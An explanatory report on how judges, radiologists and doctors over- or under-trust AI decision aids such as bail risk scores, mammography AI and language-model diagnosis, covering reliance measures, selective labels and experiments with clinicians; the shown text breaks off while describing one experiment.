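# Too much and too little trust in public-sector AI: sentencing, diagnosis and other high-stakes decisions

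## The tools, the decisions and the two ways trust goes wrong

Decision support is software that gives a person a prediction or recommendation but leaves the decision to them. Public services use it for decisions that can make someone lose their liberty, their health or their children. A judge setting bail may have an estimate of how likely the defendant is to return to court. A radiologist reading a breast scan may get an alert about a patch of tissue. Neither has to follow the software, and some laws now require this arrangement, known as human oversight. The outcome therefore depends both on how good the tool is and on how people use it, since they can follow it when it is wrong or ignore it when it is right.

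### Risk scores, and one bail hearing

A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a future event is, such as a new arrest or a child's removal from home. Most of the risk tools used in criminal courts are simpler than the label "AI" suggests. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on bail, sentencing and parole, concludes that most instruments in use rest on classical statistics. It found only one real-world system built on advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Accuracy is moderate, with six bail tools scoring between 0.64 and 0.73 on a measure of how well a tool ranks people by risk, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

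Many American courts use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a bail tool that relies on simple arithmetic. It uses nine factors covering age, the current charge and criminal history, but not race or gender. Staff fill it in from official records. APPR publishes the tool's rules, and its *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) forbids staff to use anything the arrested person says in an interview.

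Suppose police arrest a 22-year-old man for shoplifting. He already has a pending charge, one misdemeanour conviction and a missed court date from last year. The point table in the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) gives him 4 points out of 7 for failure to appear: one for the pending charge, one for the conviction and two for the missed date. He gets 7 out of 13 for new criminal activity, including three for the pending charge and two for his age, and 2 out of 7 for new violent activity. Staff convert the first two totals into scores from 1 to 6 and the violence total into a yes-or-no flag.

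The next step varies by court. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) ran a randomised trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin, and describe the hearing there in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. Court employees give the judge a printout with the scores, the history behind them and a recommendation, which a fixed formula derives from the scores and local considerations. The judge also has a police officer's sworn account of the incident. The defence lawyer may mention the man's job or his family in the area, and the prosecutor may add details about the arrest. The judge then chooses between a signature bond, which releases the man on a signed promise to return, and cash bail, which requires him to deposit money with the court before his release. Wisconsin has no bail-bond industry to put up the money for him.

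Even then, the decision doesn't settle whether he goes free. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, point out that some people pay cash bail and leave, while others with signature bonds stay in jail because immigration or another authority has asked for a hold. *Triage Score* (2026), a later study of the PSA, therefore uses "release" to mean only that the judge required no cash bail.

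The same scores can also lead to different recommendations in different places. Dane County's formula could recommend cash bail, but APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) tells courts that the local table linking scores to release conditions should never include detention or money bail.

Sentencing tools work in much the same way, but the judge sees the score after a conviction and weighs it alongside punishment and deterrence. A Virginia tool, for example, picks out low-risk offenders, who may be recommended for an alternative to prison. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses public records to score calls to its child protection hotline from 1 to 20, and staff decide whether to send an investigator to the family. Spanish police use a system called VioGén, in which they answer set questions about a violent partner and the victim. It returns a risk level that guides how much protection the victim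 gets, and officers can raise that level.

### Image-reading AI, and one scan

Germany's breast-screening programme invites women aged 50 to 69 who have no symptoms. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed the introduction of a commercial AI system at 12 of the programme's sites.

A woman has four X-ray images taken, two of each breast. The software scores the examination between 0 and 1 for how suspicious it looks. The designers set the thresholds so that roughly 60% of examinations get a "normal" label, about 1.5% count as highly suspicious, and the rest get no label.

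Two radiologists then read the images independently. A radiologist using the AI viewer sees the "normal" tag in the worklist from the start, but sees the alert for a highly suspicious scan only after judging that scan clear. The software then marks the suspicious region and prompts the radiologist to accept or reject the suggestion. If either reader finds something suspicious, both discuss the case with a head radiologist. If the suspicion remains, the clinic recalls the woman for more imaging and perhaps a biopsy. Most recalls are false alarms. Of the 19,330 women recalled during the study, 2,881 had breast cancer.

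Other programmes use the software differently. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that in Sweden's MASAI trial, one radiologist read each scan with an AI score of 1 to 9, and two read each scan scoring 10. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* lists replacing one of the two human readers as one option for England's programme.

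### Language models for diagnosis

A doctor gives a large language model a written description of the patient's symptoms, history and test results, and the model returns a list of conditions that could explain the case. *Performance evaluation of large language models in the diagnosis* of emergency patients calls this list a detailed differential diagnosis. The doctor then decides which conditions to test for and treat. The patient may get the right drug sooner, or may go home with a serious condition that nobody looked for.

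An AI's written diagnosis may be harder to check than a mark on a scan. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that a doctor can inspect a marked region with little effort, whereas checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. Sánchez offers this as a hypothesis about why image tools have helped doctors more than tools that write diagnoses, but no trial in the review tested it.

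### Trust, reliance and their failures

Trust is a person's belief about how far they can depend on a tool, and reliance is how far their decision follows its output. Much of this vocabulary comes from research on operators of industrial machinery, especially Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. They class trust as an attitude based on beliefs and distinguish it from reliance because other factors affect whether trust leads to reliance. For example, an operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. People also rely on tools to save time or reduce their workload, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes, so heavy use is poor evidence of strong trust.

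Trust miscalibration is a mismatch between how much a person trusts a tool and how well it performs on the cases at hand. Over-trust is trusting a tool more than its performance warrants, and it shows when people follow the tool's mistakes. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Under-trust is trusting a tool less than its performance warrants, and it shows when people ignore the tool's correct advice. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the second reader missed 45 cancers, including 13 that the AI had flagged and the reader had dismissed.

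A single mistake doesn't prove that someone trusts a tool too much or too little. Someone who follows a tool that is right 95 times in 100 will sometimes accept wrong advice, and may have had no better option at the time. Researchers often count individual cases anyway. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), for example, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Such counts measure behaviour, so researchers have to infer the beliefs behind it.

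Two tendencies lead people into these errors. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output and stop looking for evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence of this bias in AI-assisted medical diagnosis, and adds that its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to avoid or discount algorithmic advice, often after seeing it err.

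An override is any decision that departs from the tool's recommendation, and the term implies no blame. The PSA uses almost nothing from the police officer's account of the incident, so a judge who reads about a threat there and departs from the recommendation may well be right. Other overrides follow the user's prior opinion. In selective adherence, users follow advice when it fits what they already believe and ignore it otherwise, so the same person can over-trust a tool in one case and under-trust it in another.

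### Wrong advice and missing warnings

Automation bias produces errors of commission and errors of omission. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as when a radiologist calls a healthy woman back for more tests because the software marked harmless tissue. An error of omission is missing something the tool did not flag. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, takes this distinction from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues.

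*Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a 2017 experiment with software that warns of dangerous prescriptions, measured both kinds of error. When the software failed to warn them, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than people working without it. They also acted on false alarms. Missing an error was 13.5% more common overall than acting on a false alarm, though the difference was statistically significant in only one of the conditions.

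Errors of omission are easier to overlook, because there is no bad advice to point to afterwards. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten NHS readers examined breast scans with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The study was small and its organisers had packed the test set with AI errors, so the size of the drop is weak evidence of what would happen in an ordinary clinic.

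In the German screening data, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans the software tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on scans with no label. The tag is partly meant to save that time, but by reading faster, radiologists could also miss a cancer that the software had missed. Those in the AI group still found 20 cancers among the scans tagged normal.

### When people learn that they were wrong

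In breast screening, a false positive (acting on a disease that is not there) comes to light quickly because the woman returns for tests, and a biopsy can show whether she has cancer. A false negative, a disease that the reader missed, takes longer to discover. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* reports 18 cancers that doctors diagnosed a median of 239 days after a clear scan. The German radiologists saw 2,233 alerts about scans they had just judged clear and rejected 1,156 of them. Eisemann and colleagues expect to need two to three years of follow-up to learn whether those rejections were correct.

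The pattern is reversed in bail decisions. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, a new arrest may reveal the mistake, but nobody finds out if the judge jails someone who would have stayed out of trouble. This is the selective labels problem, in which the outcome is visible only for some decisions. A judge who learns from experience will therefore learn mostly about the dangers of leniency. Arrests are also an imperfect measure of crime, since they record only what police noticed and many crimes go unreported.

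There is rarely a clear way to check whether a sentence was right. A new conviction helps show whether the risk score was accurate, but not whether three years was a just sentence, because the judge was also trying to punish and deter. Some advice from language models is hard to check for a similar reason. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) starts from the observation that many of the decisions people bring to these models have no right answer.

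The harm from a false positive also differs. A patient recalled needlessly may suffer anxiety and perhaps a needle biopsy, while a defendant held needlessly overnight loses their liberty without having been convicted. Someone has to decide how many false positives to accept in order to avoid one false negative, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi rightly treat the cut-off for "high risk" as a value judgment that no amount of data can settle.

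### Why a remedy for one error can feed the other

Suppose a tool gives yes-or-no advice and is right in 90 cases out of 100. A user who always follows it makes 10 errors. After a training course warns about AI mistakes, the user starts overriding 20 recommendations in every 100, without knowing which are wrong. On average, this corrects 2 of the 10 errors but introduces 18 new ones. The user now follows bad advice in 8 cases instead of 10, but makes 26 errors in total. Encouraging trust in the tool can also increase errors if a user's overrides were mostly correct, because the user may start following bad advice they would have rejected.

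Trusting all of a tool's advice more, or all of it less, reduces one kind of error but increases the other, unless the user also gets better at telling good advice from bad. Users also differ in which error they tend to make. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of quiz teams with AI helpers, some strong teams tended to reject correct answers from the AI, while weak ones tended to accept wrong answers. A blanket warning against trusting the AI would probably have helped the weak teams and hurt the strong ones, though a quiz is very different from a courtroom.

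Eisemann and colleagues say the German software limits automation bias by holding back its alerts until the radiologist has reached a view. They also acknowledge that its "normal" tag may exploit the same bias to cut needless recalls.

### What each kind of study can show

In a laboratory experiment, researchers know the right answer and can plant wrong advice, so they can directly count how often participants follow wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice. But experiments are less realistic, because participants are often volunteers, their decisions don't affect real defendants or patients, and the advice may be wrong far more often than a working tool's.

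In randomised trials in courts and clinics, chance determines which cases staff handle with the tool. The two groups of cases are then alike on average, so a difference in decisions or outcomes too large to be explained by chance is probably due to the tool. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that this design can show whether a tool raises or lowers judges' error rate, even though selective labels prevent researchers from measuring the error rate itself.

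Administrative records cover far more real decisions, including the overrides, but staff and agencies choose when to use a tool, and that choice can distort the comparison. In the German study, some radiologists used the AI viewer mainly for scans already tagged "normal", and the researchers had to change their analysis plan to correct for this. Interviews and recorded meetings can reveal reasons that no database records, such as a caseworker's fear of blame, though they don't show how common those reasons are. Official inquiries can trace a single failure from the software contract to the person harmed, but because they begin with a disaster, they don't show how often the same arrangement works.

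## How to tell whether trust fits the tool

An agency can easily count how often its staff override a tool. That count alone doesn't show whether they trust the tool too much or too little, because it leaves out which recommendations they overrode.

### Two workers with the same override rate

Suppose a tool gives yes-or-no advice in 1,000 cases and is right in 900. Two workers each override it 100 times. With only two possible answers, an override gives a correct decision if the advice was wrong and an incorrect one if the advice was right.

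| | Worker A | Worker B |
|---|---|---|
| Follows right advice | 810 | 870 |
| Overrides right advice | 90 | 30 |
| Follows wrong advice | 90 | 30 |
| Overrides wrong advice | 10 | 70 |
| Correct decisions | 820 | 940 |

Both workers override 10% of the advice. But Worker B's overrides add 40 correct decisions to the tool's 900, while Worker A's remove 80.

The two workers differ on two other rates. The rate of following wrong advice is the share of the tool's mistakes that a worker accepts, which is 90% for Worker A and 30% for Worker B. The rate of rejecting right advice is the share of the tool's correct recommendations that a worker overrides, which is 10% for Worker A and about 3% for Worker B. Worker A overrides one in ten recommendations whether they are right or wrong, which is no better than choosing which ones to override at random.

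Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work out how the share of advice a person follows limits their accuracy. If a tool is right 90% of the time and a person follows 90% of its advice, the person's final accuracy can be anywhere from 80% to 100%. Someone who can't tell good advice from bad should expect 82%, which is Worker A's score. The override rate alone is enough to show that anyone who overrides more than 20% of this tool's advice is less accurate than the tool. Only 10% of the advice is wrong, so their overrides introduce more errors than they correct.

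Agreement rates are also a poor measure of reliance. In the Dane County bail trial, according to figures from Ben-Michael and colleagues, the judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in about 70% of hearings where the judge had not seen it and about 75% of those where the judge had. Most of that agreement would have happened without the tool, so it can't count as reliance.

### Measures that use the person's first answer

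Suppose a doctor would have missed a tumour anyway, and the tool misses it too. The rate of following wrong advice counts this as a failure of reliance, although the tool changed nothing. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, avoid the problem by asking people for an answer before they see the advice and again afterwards. They count only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ, and calculate two measures:

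- Relative AI reliance: among cases where the person was wrong at first and the tool was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: among cases where the person was right at first and the tool was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

A perfect user would score 100% on both measures. Schemmer and colleagues tried them on 200 online volunteers, who had to spot fake hotel reviews chosen so that the advice was right half the time. Volunteers who saw plain advice scored 72% on self-reliance and 30% on AI reliance, which means they kept 72% of their right answers and 70% of their wrong ones. They seem mostly to have stuck with whatever they thought first, which casts doubt on the researchers' reading of the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. Other volunteers, who saw the words behind the tool's prediction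 highlighted, kept 69% of their right answers and 61% of their wrong ones, which suggests a slight ability to tell right advice from wrong.

Researchers have not agreed on a standard measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed 22 experiments. Ten used simple rates like those for Workers A and B, ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two measured whether the tool's influence had improved or worsened the person's answer. Twenty of the 22 recruited lay people, so even well-designed measures have mostly been applied to people with no professional experience of the task.

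Asking for a first answer also changes the task. In the Dane County hearings where the judge saw the PSA, the printout came with the rest of the file, so the judge gave no first answer to compare with the final decision. Schoeffer and colleagues add that people may cling to an answer once they have given it, which could explain some of the stubbornness in the hotel experiment.

### Following the tool too often, or in the wrong cases

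Two workers can follow a tool equally often but differ in their ability to tell good advice from bad. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, measure these separately. They define reliance as the probability that a person follows the tool when it disagrees with the person's own first answer. They calculate how many points a person loses by following the tool too much or too little, and how many by following it in the wrong cases.

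Suppose Workers A and B give identical first answers, which differ from the tool's in 200 of the 1,000 cases. In those 200, the tool is right 120 times and the workers are right 80 times. In the other 800, the workers and the tool agree, and they are right 780 times. A worker who picked the right answer in every disagreement would follow the tool 120 times and make 980 correct decisions overall.

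Workers A and B each follow the tool in only 100 disagreements and override it in the other 100. Even a perfect judge of advice who followed the tool that often could get no more than 960 cases right, because at least 20 of the 100 overrides would reject right advice. Both workers therefore have a reliance loss of 20 correct decisions. The rest of the shortfall is discrimination loss, the correct decisions lost by following the tool in the wrong cases. Worker B, who got 940 right, lost 20 this way, and Worker A, who got 820 right, lost 140.

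Guo and colleagues divide these losses by the most that a person and tool could gain by working together. Here that is 80, because together they could score 980 and the tool alone scores 900. Both workers then have a reliance loss of 0.25, while discrimination loss is 1.75 for Worker A and 0.25 for Worker B. Reaching 980 is possible only if each file contains enough information to show who is right. Real files often aren't that clear, so the researchers also calculate a lower estimate.

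The way researchers assess trust can change what they conclude is wrong with it. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis found that people did follow it more often than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions, so a general warning about AI would probably have helped less than information about where it tends to fail.

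A person with a small reliance loss may still do better by relying on the tool at a different rate. The calculation compares people with someone who can choose perfectly, and that person would override the tool 80 times. Worker A can't choose well at all, and would make 80 more correct decisions by never overriding it.

### How to combine two readings

The measures described so far score decisions after the fact. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given evidence, gives the belief a person should have when making the decision.

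Suppose 10% of patients like the one in front of a doctor have a certain disease. Each taken alone, the doctor's reading of the scan puts the probability at 30% and the tool's puts it at 60%.

It is easiest to work in odds, which are the probability that the patient has the disease divided by the probability that they don't. The base rate of 10% gives odds of 1 to 9. The doctor's reading raises them to 3 to 7, which multiplies them by about 3.9. The tool's reading raises them from 1 to 9 to 6 to 4, which multiplies them by 13.5. If the two readings are independent, both multipliers apply:

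1/9 × 3.9 × 13.5 ≈ 5.8, or a probability of about 85%.

The answer is higher than either reading because each is separate evidence of disease. Averaging the two gives 45%, which is far too low.

The doctor's and the tool's readings are independent if knowing one doesn't help predict the other among patients who have the disease, and the same is true among patients who don't. Two readings of the same image will rarely meet that condition. If the tool's score already reflects everything the doctor noticed, the doctor's reading adds no information and the probability stays at 60%. A doctor who also knows the patient's history may have something to add, and the correct probability will then usually be between 60% and 85%.

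In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) use a benchmark of this kind that allows for any amount of overlap. They found radiologists falling short of it in two ways. Automation neglect is giving the tool's evidence too little weight. If the readings are independent and the doctor counts the tool's evidence at half strength (by taking the square root of 13.5), the doctor arrives at 61% instead of the correct 85%. Signal dependence neglect is treating overlapping evidence as independent, as when a doctor whose own reading adds nothing arrives at 85% instead of staying at 60%.

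Automation neglect wastes some of the tool's information, but Agarwal and colleagues show that someone who makes only this error still decides better with the tool than without it. Signal dependence neglect can make a person decide worse than if they had never seen the tool's output, because they count the same evidence twice.

The overlap also affects what counts as under-trust. A final belief of 61% is much too low if the readings are independent, but almost exactly right if the doctor's reading adds nothing. A researcher who saw only the two readings and the final belief couldn't tell which was the case.

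### When nobody sees the right answer

Scoring Workers A and B requires knowing the right answer in all 1,000 cases. In many public services nobody knows all of these answers, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. This is called the selective labels problem.

Suppose a bail tool recommends detaining 200 people. The judge releases 100 of them anyway, and 15 of those commit a new crime. Nobody learns how many of the 100 detained people would have done the same if released. It could be none or all of them, so the tool's warnings were right for somewhere between 15 and 115 of the 200 people. That range is too wide to show whether the judge overrides the tool too often.

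If the detained people were like the released ones, the total would be 30. But the judge may have released those who seemed safest in court, using details the tool didn't have, and then 30 would be too low.

The same gap appears at a child-maltreatment hotline described in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), where the agency sees the outcome only if staff decide to screen the case in. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists diagnostic testing, hiring and policing among the settings where researchers have met the problem. Agarwal and colleagues faced it with chest X-rays, because most chest conditions have no definitive test, and whether a patient gets one of the tests that do exist depends on the radiologist's recommendation. They used the combined opinion of five experienced radiologists as the right answer instead.

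Selective labels can also distort the tool itself. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that developers build bail tools from records of people whom earlier judges released, so the records lack the outcomes of those who stayed in jail. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes may be too high where accuracy matters most. An agency could then wrongly conclude that its tool meets the EU AI Act's requirement of appropriate accuracy.

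Liu and colleagues describe two options. Researchers can report the whole range that the data allow, such as the 15 to 115 above, or they can get a single figure by assuming that people with the same recorded characteristics carry the same risk whether or not a judge released them. That assumption is hard to defend for bail, because judges see and hear things that aren't recorded in the data.

A randomised trial solves part of the problem. The method of Ben-Michael and colleagues works because about the same number of defendants in each group would not commit a new crime if released. Suppose judges handle 1,000 cases without a score and release 700 people, of whom 140 commit a new crime and 560 don't. They handle another 1,000 with the score and release 680, of whom 120 commit a new crime and 560 don't. The judges released the same number of harmless people in both groups, so they must also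 have detained about the same number of harmless people, whatever that number is. The only difference is 20 fewer releases that led to a crime, so the score prevented about 20 errors.

The calculation works only if the score affects defendants solely through the judge's decision. If a judge told a defendant about a high score and this changed the defendant's behavior, the comparison would mix the effect of the decision with the effect of learning the score.

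Vardi and Sedoc propose testing a language model's advice on questions with no right answer by rewording the question or adding reasonable detail, then checking whether the recommendation stays the same. If it does, that is some reason to rely on the advice, though a model can also be consistently wrong.

### Overrides that reflect a different goal

Even when every outcome is known, an override that looks like a mistake may reflect a different view of which mistakes are worse. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, a person acts when the odds of the bad outcome exceed the weight that person gives to a false positive divided by the weight given to a false negative.

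Two judges may agree that a defendant has a 30% chance of committing a new crime but disagree about whether to detain him. One considers releasing someone who would offend four times as bad as detaining someone who would not, so she detains anyone whose risk is above 20%. The other considers the two errors equally bad and detains only above 50%. If a tool also estimates the risk at 30% and recommends detention above 20%, the first judge follows the recommendation and the second overrides it, although both agree with the tool's estimate.

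McLaughlin and Spiess mention in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) that judges in Virginia were less willing to accept harsh recommendations for young defendants, perhaps because sentencing custom treats youth as a reason for leniency. If a tool predicts only new crimes, we can't tell from its predictions whether such a judge is wrong.

Researchers can partly separate beliefs from goals by asking for a probability as well as a decision, but the two answers don't always match. In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, which Guo and colleagues reanalysed, lay participants estimated defendants' chances of re-arrest and also gave yes-or-no predictions. No single probability cut-off separated the yes predictions from the no predictions.

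### When departing from the tool is costly

People may also follow advice that they believe is wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess study this with a principal–agent model, an economic model in which one party sets the terms on which another decides. The principal is the algorithm's designer, and the agent is the person who decides, such as a judge choosing between detention (the "safe" option) and release (the "risky" one).

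The judge and the algorithm each have information the other lacks, and both are meant to avoid the same two errors: detaining someone harmless and releasing someone who offends. But an error is worse for the judge personally if it goes against the algorithm's recommendation, so the recommendation becomes a default as well as a piece of information.

Write *c* for the cost of detaining someone harmless, *C* for the cost of releasing someone who offends, and *D* for the extra cost to the judge if that release went against a recommendation to detain. Without the extra cost, the judge should release anyone whose risk is at or below

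c / (c + C).

After a recommendation to detain, the judge's cut-off falls to

c / (c + C + D).

With costs of 1 and 4, the ordinary cut-off is 20%. An extra cost of 5 lowers it to 10%. Suppose the judge has weighed everything, including the recommendation, and correctly estimates a defendant's risk at 15%. Releasing him would be better for both the public and the principal, but the judge detains him because 15% is above the lowered cut-off.

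This looks like over-trust to an observer, even though the judge has assessed the tool correctly. The same can happen with recommendations to release, if detaining someone against one has its own extra downside. McLaughlin and Spiess expect that downside to be smaller, partly because needless detentions rarely come to light.

The extra penalty may come from audits, public criticism or, for doctors, fear of a malpractice case. It may also be psychological. In prospect theory, an account of how people make risky choices, people feel a loss relative to a reference point more strongly than an equal gain. If the recommendation sets the reference point and losses weigh twice as much as gains, the judge's cut-off in the example falls from 20% to about 11%.

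In the model, a judge who faces a larger extra penalty for wrongly rejecting the recommendation follows it at least as often and makes decisions that are no better and usually worse. The effect is greatest in uncertain cases, because a judge who is sure of the outcome does not fear making an error. If the penalty is high and the judge knows much more than the algorithm, giving the recommendation can lead to worse decisions than giving none. This could not happen if the judge understood the advice and faced no such penalty.

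McLaughlin and Spiess conclude that designers should not always have an algorithm recommend the decision it would make by itself. If judges are afraid to defy a recommendation to detain, the algorithm should generally recommend detention less often. It could also return "don't know", or withhold its score in borderline cases, where the score is least informative and the judge's own knowledge may matter most. Withholding a score loses information, so it helps only if the pressure to conform does more harm than the information does good.

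These results come from a mathematical model and depend on its assumptions that the judge interprets the recommendation correctly and shares the principal's view of the two errors. If their priorities differ, pressure to follow the tool may improve decisions by the principal's standards.

Under this model, over-reliance is also harder to correct. A judge who over-trusts the tool would give a risk estimate too close to the tool's, whereas a judge who fears blame would give a sound estimate and detain anyway. Teaching judges about the tool's errors might help those who over-trust it, but those who fear blame already know when the tool is wrong.

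## Experiments with doctors

Several research groups have given radiologists, pathologists and general physicians advice that the researchers knew to be right or wrong. Most looked for over-trust and found it, especially among the least experienced doctors. But the largest radiology experiment found that doctors gave the AI too little weight.

### False alarms on scans

In an older mammography experiment, which Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists classified breast scans with a suggestion beside each one, and 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists classified the scan correctly 19.8% of the time, the moderately experienced 24.8% and the most experienced 45.5%. Sánchez doesn't think studies like this one can establish how large the effect is in practice.

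The mistakes in that experiment were planted, whereas Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, used mistakes that a commercial product had made. They used 20 brain scans from an outpatient practice in Munich that routinely runs software to find aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst and bleed into the brain. On ten of the scans, the software had marked at least one harmless feature, such as a looping vessel.

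Nine radiologists read every scan twice, once with the software's marks and once without, at least four weeks apart. Three were residents (doctors training as specialists) with a year or less in neuroradiology, three were qualified radiologists and three qualified neuroradiologists. The researchers first showed them five correct marks to build their trust, and told them to look at the marks before the original images. Both steps probably made the marks more persuasive than they would be for a radiologist who looks at the scan first.

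Without the marks, the residents rated the harmless spots "certainly clear" 19 times out of 30. With the marks, they did so 7 times, and their recommendations for a follow-up MRI scan at those spots rose from 9 to 21. The neuroradiologists gave that rating 19 times in each round.

But the residents also gained the most from the software. They found 69% of the aneurysms alone and all of them with the software. They also correctly cleared fewer of the patients without an aneurysm, 66% compared with 81% alone, though the sample was too small to rule out chance. Because a missed aneurysm can kill and a false alarm usually means another scan, these residents may well have served patients better by following the software's marks, even though some were false alarms.

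Two of the radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up a marked finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. This is the fear of blame that McLaughlin and Spiess model. That fear can't fully explain the residents' behavior, because their ratings of whether an aneurysm was present rose along with their requests for scans.

A recent experiment in Turkey found a similar divide by experience. For *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 written breast-imaging cases that ChatGPT had invented and two radiologists had checked. Each case had two versions, both with an "AI estimated" cancer risk. The estimate was sound in one version and off by 33 to 80 percentage points in the other. No resident saw both versions of a case.

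Residents in their first three years chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimates were sound and in 45.3% when they were wrong. On the cancers their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%, although each figure rests on only 25 answers. Residents in their fourth and fifth years scored 90.7% and 89.3%.

The residents also rated their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5. The senior group gave sound estimates a median of 5 and wrong ones a median of 1, while the junior group's medians were 4 and 3. The juniors were somewhat less confident in the wrong estimates, but many still acted on them.

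### Estimates that move towards the AI

Pathologists sometimes have to estimate a number, such as the percentage of cells in a tissue image that are tumour cells. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to do this for 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, for the same images with an AI's estimate beside them. In each round, half the images had a time limit.

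The AI made the experts more accurate overall, but wrong advice overturned correct first estimates at a rate of about 7%. An earlier review had found rates of 6% to 11% in other medical specialties. These figures look small next to the mammography results partly because they count only correct judgments that became wrong after the advice. The mammography results may also include errors that radiologists would have made without a wrong suggestion.

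To see how far advice pulls a numerical judgment, researchers often use the weight of advice:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If an expert first says 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, the expert has moved halfway to the AI's estimate and given it a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the expert ignored the advice, and 1 means the expert adopted it in full. Rosbach and colleagues report that people typically give outside advice a weight of about 0.3, and that general practitioners in a study of AI cancer-risk scores gave it 0.54.

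The researchers analysed their own data with a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence on the final answer as the expert's own first estimate. They call this anchoring bias, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen. That label seems too strong for the average result, because people should give roughly equal weight to their own judgment and to independent advice that is about as good, and the experts' accuracy improved. The overturned correct answers are better evidence of over-trust.

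Time pressure didn't make those reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger, because the experts relied more on the AI's estimates, including the bad ones. Experts with more professional experience, and those who had been more confident when working alone, relied on the AI less.

### Wrong diagnoses from ChatGPT

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested what happens when a language model sometimes gives doctors wrong advice. Between June and August 2025, they ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

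Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual reference sources. The researchers gave 22 physicians the recommendations as the model had written them, and gave the other 22 the same recommendations with deliberate errors added to three of the six. Three physicians who didn't know which group each answer came from then scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

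Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given advice containing planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time in the first group and 76.1% in the second, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (interval 10.0 to 26.6).

These averages cover all six cases, including the three where both groups received the same advice. If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, it averaged about 28 points per case.

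Over-trust doesn't account for all of that loss, however. The control group had sound advice on six cases and the other group had it on three, so a physician who spotted and ignored every planted error would still have gone without whatever help sound advice would have given. Because no group worked without ChatGPT, the trial can't separate the harm done by bad advice from the effect of lacking good advice. The experiment with Turkish residents has the same limitation. The trial also had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced the effect. It does establish that 20 hours of training and a free choice about using the model left physicians far from immune to bad advice. A follow-up trial has tested warning signals as a remedy.

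### A false label that seemed to come true

A doctor may use the same tool for months and see how the patients fare, which in principle should expose a bad tool. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether it does, using two online experiments with a total of 223 physicians.

In the first experiment, 105 physicians with an average of 13 years in practice imagined treating an invented disease, "Lyndsay syndrome", with a drug still under development. They saw 60 patients one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified 30 as highly sensitive to the drug and the other 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

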